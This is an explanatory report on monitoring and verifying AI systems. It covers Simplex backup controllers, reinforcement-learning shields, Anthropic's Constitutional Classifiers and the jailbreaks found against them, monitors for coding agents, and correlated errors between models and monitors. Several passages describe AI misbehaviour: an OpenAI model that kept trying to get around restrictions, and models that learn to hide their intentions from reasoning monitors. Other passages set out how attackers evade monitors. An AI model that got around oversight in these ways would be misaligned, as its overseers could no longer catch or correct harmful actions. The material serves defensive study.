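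In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says commercial models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. According to Ammann's thesis, ARIA moved the £18 million reserved for the cancelled work to general tools for writing and checking proofs.

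ARIA later also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the original plan assumed dangerous AI might not become openly available. If anyone can download a powerful model, they can run it without a gatekeeper. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

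ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team for building security-critical software, with proposals due in October 2026. The earlier projects on physical systems continue to their scheduled end, and Ammann still wants to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

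ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI and the state of politics, so the change doesn't show that proofs about physical systems failed. But it postpones the demonstration that the original proposal most needed. Software is easier to verify than physical systems because a formal description can match a program exactly. Ammann points to an American military research programme in which verified software, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks on a helicopter and other real systems. Those proofs protected the helicopter's computers but didn't show that it would fly safely in every wind.

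### A backup controller that can always take over

The payment program can safely refuse any doubtful request, but the controller of a moving vehicle can't safely stop giving commands, because the vehicle would keep rolling.

The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, solves this with two controllers. A complex one, which may be a neural network, normally drives the vehicle, and a simple, verified one is the backup. A small switching program hands control to the backup before the vehicle reaches a state from which the backup could not recover. Ammann's thesis includes the same arrangement of main controller, monitor and backup as a possible target for certification.

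Suppose the manufacturer uses a self-driving cart in its warehouse, and the backup controller does nothing but brake. The cart moves towards a wall at speed *v*. It can accelerate by at most *a*, it brakes at a rate of at least *b*, and the switching program makes a decision every *T* seconds. The learned controller may keep driving only if the distance *d* to the wall satisfies:

$$d\ \ge\ vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}$$

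The first two terms together give the farthest the cart can travel before the next decision. The last is the distance it then needs to stop. At 2 metres per second, with *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *T* = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 1.31 metres. If the cart is 1.4 metres from the wall, the learned controller may take any action for the next tenth of a second, including accelerating. At 1.3 metres, braking overrides the controller, and the cart stops after one metre.

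The proof is an induction like the one for the payment program. If the cart can stop in time now and the check succeeds, it can still stop in time at the next decision. If the check fails, the cart brakes immediately. The proof doesn't depend on the neural network's size or training.

The values of *a* and *b*, the position of the wall and the accuracy of the sensors do matter. If the floor is wet and *b* is really 1, the cart needs two metres to stop. It starts braking 1.3 metres from the wall and hits it at about 1.2 metres per second. The manufacturer can assume a wet floor from the start, but then the brakes take over about 2.4 metres from the wall, which makes the cart less useful in narrow spaces.

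Sha's 2001 article on the design gives the example of the Boeing 777, which paired a sophisticated flight controller with a simpler one based on the older 747's. Moon and Varshney mention an even simpler backup in nuclear reactors, where gravity pulls the control rods into the core if active control is lost. This mechanism needs only gravity and a clear path for the rods.

### Shields for learning systems

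Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and learns from rewards. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues presented it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Without a shield, the system may have to cause accidents to learn to avoid them. The shield either removes unsafe actions from the system's options or replaces an unsafe action after the system chooses it, both during training and afterwards.

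Before training starts, a program works out which states are safe using a model of the surroundings. It begins with all states in which no accident has happened. It then removes every state in which each available action could lead to a state outside the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. What remains is the largest set *S* in which:

$$\forall s \in S\ \ \exists a\ \ \forall s' \in \mathrm{Next}(s,a):\ \ s' \in S$$

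Next(*s*, *a*) contains every state that could follow if the system takes action *a* in state *s*. The shield allows an action only if all of these states are in *S*.

Suppose a cart moves on a floor divided into squares and must never touch a person. A cart in an otherwise empty dead-end aisle could be trapped if a person standing at the entrance walks in. The program therefore rules out the states in which the cart is in the aisle and a person is at the entrance, as well as earlier states that could force the cart into that position. Unlike an ordinary run-time monitor, the shield can act early because it has a model of what could happen next.

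The model has to include everything that people on the floor might do. If it assumes that a person moves at most one square at a time, the shield can fail when someone runs. The number of states also grows quickly. With ten people and one cart on a floor of 100 squares, there are about 10<sup>22</sup> combinations of positions. Designers therefore have to simplify the model, and the guarantee holds only if each simplification errs on the side of caution.

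### What the models leave out

Andrew Dickson's essay questions whether this approach can extend to the AI threats people fear most. Formal proofs start from complete rules, and Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology don't have them. Even with complete rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. Dickson also doubts that strong proofs about the real world will come soon.

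Omohundro replied that physicists do know the fundamental laws behind everyday life: the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity. Engineers have reliable models of fluids, materials and electronics that rest on those laws. Other readers disputed how much this helps. One pointed out that nobody could use the fundamental laws alone to predict in detail how water freezes under pressure. In practice, engineers choose a different approximation for each problem, test it by experiment and add a safety margin.

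Both sides seem right about different things. A proof about the cart can use a lower limit on its braking rate instead of particle physics, and the manufacturer can measure that limit on dry, wet and oily floors. The switching program can also allow for imperfect knowledge of the starting conditions. If the sensor can be wrong by 5 centimetres, the program subtracts that much from every reading. For the cart, safety margins therefore address Dickson's first two objections, though someone must still make sure that the limits hold when the tyres wear out.

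Tegmark and Omohundro propose that machines for making DNA should have to prove that their products can't harm humans, and adding a margin wouldn't make this feasible. *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates that it would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The number isn't meant literally, but the reason behind it is sound. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so they can't list the ways a new sequence might interfere with it. If a world model leaves out an unknown interaction, nothing in the model shows that it is missing.

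Even software has this problem when it affects other systems. A reader of Dickson's essay imagines a program that sends a series of harmless-looking requests to an online database and triggers an unknown bug. A proof that the program never does this would need a description of every system it might contact, including any bugs. Omohundro usually answers that engineers should design systems to be verifiable. That works for systems the engineers control, such as the payment program, but they can't redesign everyone else's databases or the human immune system.

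Self-driving cars raise both kinds of problem. Omohundro wants manufacturers to supply machine-checkable certificates for several levels of safety, from the software up to the effects on society. A certificate that the car keeps a safe braking distance is realistic under stated assumptions about roads and brakes. Omohundro also gives the example of a criminal who takes over many cars and blocks the roads to extort money. Engineers can try to prove that the cars reject unauthorised commands, but they can't prove that no authorised user will send ten cars to the same junction for a bad purpose, because the cars' movements could look the same as ordinary traffic.

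Dickson's doubt about timing has held up less well. In 2024, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at a PhD level by 2026. Since then, Moon and Varshney have had language models write complete proofs about a small agent framework, and ARIA has cancelled its training project because general models were improving so fast. Stronger AI may well make it much easier to prove properties of controllers and operating systems. It could also help biologists discover what an unknown piece of RNA does, but they would need experiments to establish that before anyone could use it in a proof.

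## How well do separate monitoring models work?

Rule C, which forbids deceiving suppliers, is too vague to check with a proof or a policy engine, but most people who know the facts can recognise a breach. A monitoring model learns from examples and gives each text or action a score. A program then blocks or reports anything that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also stops more harmless messages.

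### Training a monitor from a written rule

The AI company Anthropic has published detailed tests of monitors that keep its Claude models from giving out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first version. The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. Training takes four steps:

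1. A language model without refusal training writes requests for the items on both lists.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers.
3. Software translates, rewords and disguises the examples, so that the monitor also learns to recognise unusual forms.
4. Fine-tuning on these examples turns another language model into the monitor.

For Rule C, the manufacturer could forbid inventing a rival offer or a deadline, but permit asking for a discount, mentioning a real offer or declining to reveal the budget. The permitted list matters because a monitor trained only on lies might treat all hard bargaining as deception.

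The monitor can recognise an invented offer only if it also has the quotes that have arrived. These should come from the purchasing database, because the agent's summary could contain the same lie. A harmful answer about weapons is usually recognisable from the text alone, so we can't use Anthropic's results to predict how accurate a monitor for Rule C would be.

### Where to put the monitor

A monitor can judge only the material it receives. Each placement below catches some breaches of Rule C and can miss others:

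| What the monitor reads | Breach it can catch | Breach it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's input | An employee's instruction to invent a rival offer | A bluff that the agent makes up itself |
| The agent's output | "We have an offer at $9" when there is none | A false "Yes, we do" when a supplier asks about rival offers |
| The whole exchange | The false "Yes, we do" | Contradictory claims to two suppliers in separate conversations |
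| The sequence of messages and actions | The contradictory claims | A lie about something missing from the record |

Reading more text costs more, and the extra text may include something an attacker planted to mislead the monitor.

In a chat, users expect to see the answer while the model is still writing it. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained their output monitor to give a new score after every word fragment. If the score crosses the threshold, the program stops the answer, but the user keeps the text that has already appeared. Continuous scoring isn't necessary for the purchasing agent's e-mails, because a program can hold each one until the monitor has checked the whole message.

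### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype that prioritized security far above convenience. They invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer nearly all forbidden questions in a field. In an estimated 4,720 hours of work (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), nobody submitted a method that got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product.

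A later version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, was practical to use. It refused an additional 0.38% of conversations, or 19 in a sample of 5,000, and required 23.7% more computing. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The people who spent thousands of hours attacking the system in the 2025 study tested an earlier version, so the 0.38% figure doesn't apply to the system they attacked.

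People later broke the first generation. Anthropic reports that a bounty programme produced one universal jailbreak. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested their own implementation of the design and recorded four attacks that got the model to answer every target question with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The main weakness was that separate monitors read the input and the output, and attackers found ways to make each look harmless on its own.

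The prototype also had an ordinary software bug that made one jailbreak appear to succeed completely. After the monitor flagged an answer, the surrounding program could still send the user up to 128 more fragments. This was a failure of complete mediation, and a more accurate monitor wouldn't have prevented it.

### A cheap probe in front of a stronger classifier

Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the separate monitors for requests and answers with an exchange classifier, which reads both together. This made attacks harder but raised the monitoring cost by half. To save money, they then added a much cheaper check that runs before it.

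That check is a linear probe. While a language model writes, its layers produce long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. It then averages the sums, during training over the last 16 fragments, so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\left(w\cdot\psi_{t-k} + b\right)$$

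Here ψ contains the activations at one fragment, *w* the weights and *b* a constant. A high average suggests that the exchange is harmful. The probe adds very little computation because the model already computes the activations. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per fragment, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but an honest message and a deceptive one can both begin "Thank you for your quote." If every position counted equally, training would push the probe towards giving that harmless opening a 50% probability of deception. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each position a weight proportional to $e^{\bar z_t}$. The opening has a low score, so it has little effect on training, while a confident false alarm has a large effect.

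In the finished system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to an exchange classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z_{\mathrm{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\mathrm{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\mathrm{classifier}}$$

Of every 10,000 exchanges, about 550 reach the classifier and 5 end in a refusal. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a trial that ran the monitor alongside the live service for a month, on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

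Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attack queries | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

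The drop from 150 to 3.5 is the 40-fold saving that the paper reports, and the probe accounts for only part of it. The intermediate design, which put a small classifier in front of a larger one and also used newer models and better software, had already cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% in Anthropic's own implementation of the first design to 0.05%. Anthropic reports a larger drop, 87%, because it compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The version with two classifiers refused even less than the one with the probe.

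The probe is only partly outside the model it monitors. It has its own weights, but it reads the model's internal activations, which change when the model is retrained. The developer therefore has to test the probe again after each retraining, and probably retrain it too. A manufacturer that uses a commercial model over the internet can't build such a probe because it doesn't receive the activations, whereas the exchange classifier needs only the text.

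### What 1,700 hours of attacks found

People who could earn up to $35,000 spent about 1,736 hours attacking the finished system. Each attack was meant to work on eight questions about weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of key details, and an answer counted as harmful if it got at least half as many points as an unguarded model's answer. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions was a "high-risk vulnerability", and one that succeeded on all eight was a universal jailbreak.

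Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. This is a good result, but the system may still have revealed harmful information. An attack that extracted five detailed answers would not have counted as high-risk, even though one answer may be enough for some purposes.

The counts of serious weaknesses are also too small to rank the designs reliably. If the probe system were as weak as the two-classifier version, the expected number in 198,000 queries would be about 1.7, and testers would find one or none by chance nearly half the time. If it were as weak as the first design, the expected number would be 3.7, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations treat the queries as independent, but attackers usually learn from one attempt to the next. The designs also guarded different models, and four of the eight questions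 changed during the testing.

A monitor that withstands attacks by paid volunteers can still fail against other people. The version with two classifiers also went through its bounty programme without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme then found several, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Disguising a conversation to get past a monitor may also make the model less capable. In tests, Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack method and 49% with another. Cunningham and colleagues found this little reassurance, since the large difference between the two methods suggests that an attacker could find one that reduces the model's capability less.

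### Ninety true alarms among 5,000 false ones

A monitor with few errors can still produce mostly false alarms if real violations are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful exchanges | 90 | 10 |
| 9,999,900 harmless exchanges | about 5,000 | about 9,994,900 |

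Only 90 of the 5,090 alarms are true. The general formula, where *h* is the harmful share of traffic, *c* the share of harmful exchanges caught and *f* the share of harmless ones flagged, is:

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{flagged}) = \frac{c\,h}{c\,h + f\,(1-h)} \approx \frac{90}{5{,}090} \approx 1.8\%$$

Catching all 100 harmful exchanges instead of 90 would raise the share of alarms that are true only to about 2%. The service would have to cut its false alarm rate from 0.05% to 0.0009% to make half the alarms true. If there were 10,000 harmful exchanges instead of 100, 64% of the same monitor's alarms would be true, so a test with many attacks reveals little about how many alarms would be true in normal use.

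Whether these false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system just refuses to answer, it inconveniences 5,000 people out of 10 million, which a company may accept. If staff spend five minutes on each alarm, they need more than 420 hours to find 90 real cases. Closing accounts automatically would be much worse, because 98% of the people affected would be innocent.

The manufacturer has an easier problem. Its agent sends 200 messages a day, or 73,000 a year, so a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would produce about 36 false alarms a year. One employee could check them all. Even a 1% rate would produce only two a day.

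### What zero failures can support

Suppose the manufacturer tests its monitor on 1,000 deceptive messages and the monitor catches every one. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>1,000</sup>. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a perfect score would occur only 5% of the time. For *n* tests:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

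A monitor that catches every lie in 1,000 tests could still miss up to 0.3% of lies. To support a claim that it misses no more than one in a million, the manufacturer would need about three million tests without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test by the company Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 attacks on a monitored coding agent succeeded. The attacks consisted of 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. Treating all 720 as independent gives an upper limit on the success rate of 3/720, or about 0.4%, but if repetitions of a scenario tend to end the same way, the effective number of tests is closer to 72 and the limit is about 4%. The test is also weak evidence of the monitor's effect, because attacks on these models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it.

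The limit also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. The Trajectory Labs attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, so the limit doesn't cover someone who adapts an attack to the current model and monitor. The experts who broke the version with two classifiers were searching for inputs that the bounty programme had missed. The manufacturer faces a milder form of this problem whenever it updates the agent, because the new version may bluff in ways that the 1,000 test messages didn't include.

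### Monitoring an agent's actions before they run

Coding agents now use monitors in place of human approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before running most commands. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and many had probably stopped reading them. In auto mode, a separate language model judges risky actions instead.

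Simple rules first let through harmless actions, such as reading a file. The monitor then quickly decides whether to allow or block each remaining action. If it decides to block one, it examines the action again with written reasoning. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't argue the monitor into approving an action, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach the monitor directly. But this also means the monitor sometimes can't tell where the agent got a name or a number.

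The second look greatly reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through:

| Test | Quick check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real commands: harmless ones blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions beyond what the user wanted: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses its staff examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A purchasing monitor could make the same mistake by treating an employee's instruction to "do what you can to get the price down" as permission to bluff.

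Miss rates also depend heavily on the cases tested. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. This secondhand account is weak evidence for the exact rate, but it is consistent with Anthropic's finding that the difficult part is judging whether the user consented to an action.

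*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feature in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed area with limited access to files and the network. A second agent reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

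On artificial tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted and 99.3% of those caused by planted instructions. Attackers still found ways to mislead it, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of security. They also say it isn't designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims, since such a model could make a request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

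### Monitors compared with tired humans

A fair comparison for these monitors is the human reviewer they replace. For the August 2026 announcement that made auto mode the default on most plans, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one approval request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know what the study was measuring:

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed |
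|---|---|---|
| **Human blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Human allowed** | 800 | 110 |

The monitor stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, and the humans stopped 13.6%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the monitor alone. People also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic designed the study and benefits from its result, and the testers had no real project to protect. An engineer looking after a company's own database might read more carefully. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes. Even so, the decline over a session is a concern for Rule A, which relies on a human signature. If the manufacturer sets the limit so low that someone has to sign 50 payments a day, that person may give valid signatures without checking the payments carefully.

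Outside testing can improve a monitor. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The new version also caught about half of the previously missed attacks that Apollo had kept secret, which suggests that the improvement extended beyond the attacks Apollo had shared.

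### Long runs and sequences of actions

Checking one action at a time works less well when an agent runs for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a research model that kept trying to get around restrictions where earlier models had stopped. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but together led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions so far. If the monitor detects a possible attempt to get around a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.

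OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. The post gives no rates, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay. One of the misses was a command to end every process the model was allowed to stop on a machine, which did no damage only because it timed out.

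A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a larger system. The system followed a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not previously monitored all the training and test runs in which its models use tools. Now classifiers that read the model's activations check every fragment it writes and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full course of events.

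The system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even if everyone keeps to this schedule, a harmful run could continue for about an hour after the system first detects something suspicious.

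In September, OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring to customers whenever its GPT-6 Astra model uses tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" but gives no error rates for the monitor.

### Blocking, pausing and alerting

The published figures show how differently these systems spend time and computing power:

| System | Response to a flag | When it responds | Extra computing |
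|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Stops the answer | While the model is writing | About 1% for Claude Opus 4 |
| Claude Code auto mode | Refuses the action and tells the agent why | Before the action runs | A small number of fragments per action |
| OpenAI's monitoring of training and tests | Alerts staff, who can pause the run | Up to about an hour after detection | About 20% of the computing it monitors |

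The 20% is an estimated average, and the figure varies widely between tasks. It is probably much higher than the 1% because the investigators have to read long sequences of actions, while the other system judges one exchange at a time.

A blocking monitor has to be quick, and its false alarms interrupt useful work. If a monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions and every block ended the session, an agent would finish only about 2% of tasks that need 1,000 actions. Auto mode therefore lets the agent look for a safer way to continue, and stops for a human only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

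Each new attempt also gives a bad action another chance to get past the monitor. If the monitor missed 17% of such actions independently each time, an agent with three attempts would get one through 43% of the time. In practice, a monitor usually classifies the same command the same way, so the danger comes mainly from an agent that keeps changing its approach. The limit on repeated blocks therefore adds protection as well as convenience for the user.

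Alerting avoids these interruptions but can't undo an action. For Rule C, the manufacturer can check messages thoroughly and still stop a lie before it goes out, because a supplier will rarely notice if an e-mail arrives five minutes late. A fast monitor can read every message and hold the doubtful ones for a stronger model, which compares them with the quotes and the earlier correspondence. An employee needs to review only the messages that the stronger model can't settle. A live telephone negotiation would leave no time for these further checks, so the manufacturer would have to rely on the fast monitor or keep the agent off the telephone.

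## When do a monitor and its model fail together?

A second monitor helps only with the lies that the first one misses. Suppose the manufacturer runs two monitors on every message and stops the message if either raises an alarm. If each monitor misses 10% of lies, the number that get through depends on how often both miss the same lie.

### Two checks that each miss 10%

The errors of two checks are independent if a miss by one tells you nothing about whether the other has missed the same case. Score a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both checks miss, so the usual definition of correlation gives:

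$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two miss rates and *r* is the correlation between the errors. If each monitor misses 10% of lies and their errors are independent, *r* is 0 and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of lies get past both. If *r* is 0.5, 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% get past both. The second monitor still misses 10% of all lies, but it misses 55% of those the first missed.

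Two monitors can be that correlated without sharing any code or data. Suppose one lie in ten is a hint, such as "others have been more flexible on price", and the rest are plain lies. Suppose also that each monitor misses 73% of the hints and 3% of the plain lies, which is 10% of all lies. Even if the monitors' errors are independent within each group, about 5.4% of all lies get past both, because hints are hard for both to catch.

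An agent and its monitor can make the same mistake. For example, an agent negotiating with a supplier may misread the date on a rival's expired quote and tell the supplier in good faith that the offer still stands. A monitor that also misreads the date will let the false claim through.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how different models answered the same multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

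| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The most surprising pair was a Google model and one from the company Writer, which gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two models.

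Models with a common origin share more errors. On the Hugging Face data, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and another 7.6 points higher for models with the same basic architecture. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered far more. Two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average are estimated to agree about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. A manufacturer that buys its monitor and its agent from different companies therefore reduces shared errors somewhat, but two strong models may still have many in common.

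These percentages can't go into the formula as *r*, because they depend on which wrong answer the models chose, and a monitor that lets a lie through has only one wrong answer available. In a third experiment, which is closer to a monitor's work, twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared the ratings with their own for 450 pairs. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, since an odd one makes every model look wrong in the same direction. A faulty answer key would have a similar effect on the multiple-choice results, especially for strong models, because they make few other mistakes.

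Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure overlap with a score that allows for accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

For yes-or-no verdicts, *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of cases on which two models are both right or both wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two independent monitors with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 82%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, *c*<sub>obs</sub> is 91%, and κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

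Goel and colleagues measured how much the mistakes of 130 models overlapped on two sets of questions, comparing each model only with similarly accurate ones from other developers. More accurate models had more overlap in their mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. The researchers don't claim to know the cause.

Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, and neither tested the ability to spot deception. The manufacturer can measure the overlap for its own monitors by giving both monitors the same 1,000 known lies. If each misses about 100, independent errors should produce about 10 shared misses and errors correlated at 0.5 should produce about 55, a difference that a test of this size can easily detect.

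Similarity also makes a monitor more lenient. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from other models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%, against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

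### How a monitor gets into the training loop

Training can create shared failures that weren't there at the start. Suppose the manufacturer fine-tunes its agent every month on the messages the agent sent the month before. The monitor has already removed the messages it flagged, so the agent learns only from those the monitor allowed. This can train the agent against the monitor even though nobody intended it.

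Take 1,000 messages that include 90 plain lies and 10 hints, with the miss rates from above, and suppose that the retrained agent reproduces the mix of messages that got through. Ignoring false alarms, the numbers change as follows:

| Per 1,000 messages | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Plain lies | 90 | 3 |
| Hints | 10 | 8 |
| Lies the monitor catches | 90 | 5 |
| Lies the monitor misses | 10 | 6 |

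Retraining did some good, since 40% fewer lies now reach suppliers undetected, but alarms have fallen by about 94%. The monitor used to miss 10% of lies and now misses 54%, although its weights haven't changed. A manager who looked only at the number of alarms would think the problem was almost solved.

Reinforcement learning can have a worse effect than filtering, which only left the hints in place. If training rewards the agent for low prices and penalizes it for each alarm, a hint that wins a discount and escapes the monitor gets a higher reward than an honest message that wins nothing. Hints can then become more common than they were at the start. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that a model trained against a monitor of its written reasoning can learn to hide its intentions in that reasoning while it continues to misbehave.

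The manufacturer could keep the second monitor out of training and use it only to measure the result. Again, this helps less if the two monitors share errors. If their errors are independent, the second monitor still misses only 10% of the remaining lies. But if it also misses 73% of hints, it now misses 54% of the lies, the same as the first, even though no one trained against it.

Staff can also let a held-out monitor influence training. If they discard every version of the agent that it flags and keep adjusting the training until the alarms stop, they are selecting for versions that it can't catch. This pressure is much weaker than in direct training against the monitor, because staff make a few decisions while a training program makes many thousands of updates, but it grows with every version they try.

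### Keeping the reasoning away from graders

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reinforcement learning usually rewards the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that if training doesn't directly reward or punish the reasoning, it may contain things the model has learned not to show in its answers, including an intention to misbehave. This makes the reasoning useful to a monitor, but only until training starts to shape it directly.

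OpenAI made this a recommendation for developers in September 2026, when it set out early guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say that automated graders, which score a model's work during reinforcement learning, should not have access to the model's step-by-step reasoning. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning and alert staff, as long as its verdict isn't used in the reward.

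The rule is easy to break by accident. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, an OpenAI report, describes training runs in which graders could see the reasoning. OpenAI found no clear sign that the affected models had become harder to monitor, but it expects that enough pressure of this kind would make them so. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agrees with the analysis and adds that Anthropic had exposed the reasoning to graders in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models. Two leading companies made the same mistake, which suggests that developers need a technical block between the reasoning and the graders as well as a policy.

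Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the pressure completely. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so penalising what the answer reveals may also change the reasoning. OpenAI's guidelines still recommend that graders penalise models for exploiting flaws in their test environments. That is sensible, because the alternative is to reward the exploits, but it favours exploits that the graders don't recognise. Monitors that look for the same signs as the graders will then have more trouble finding those exploits.

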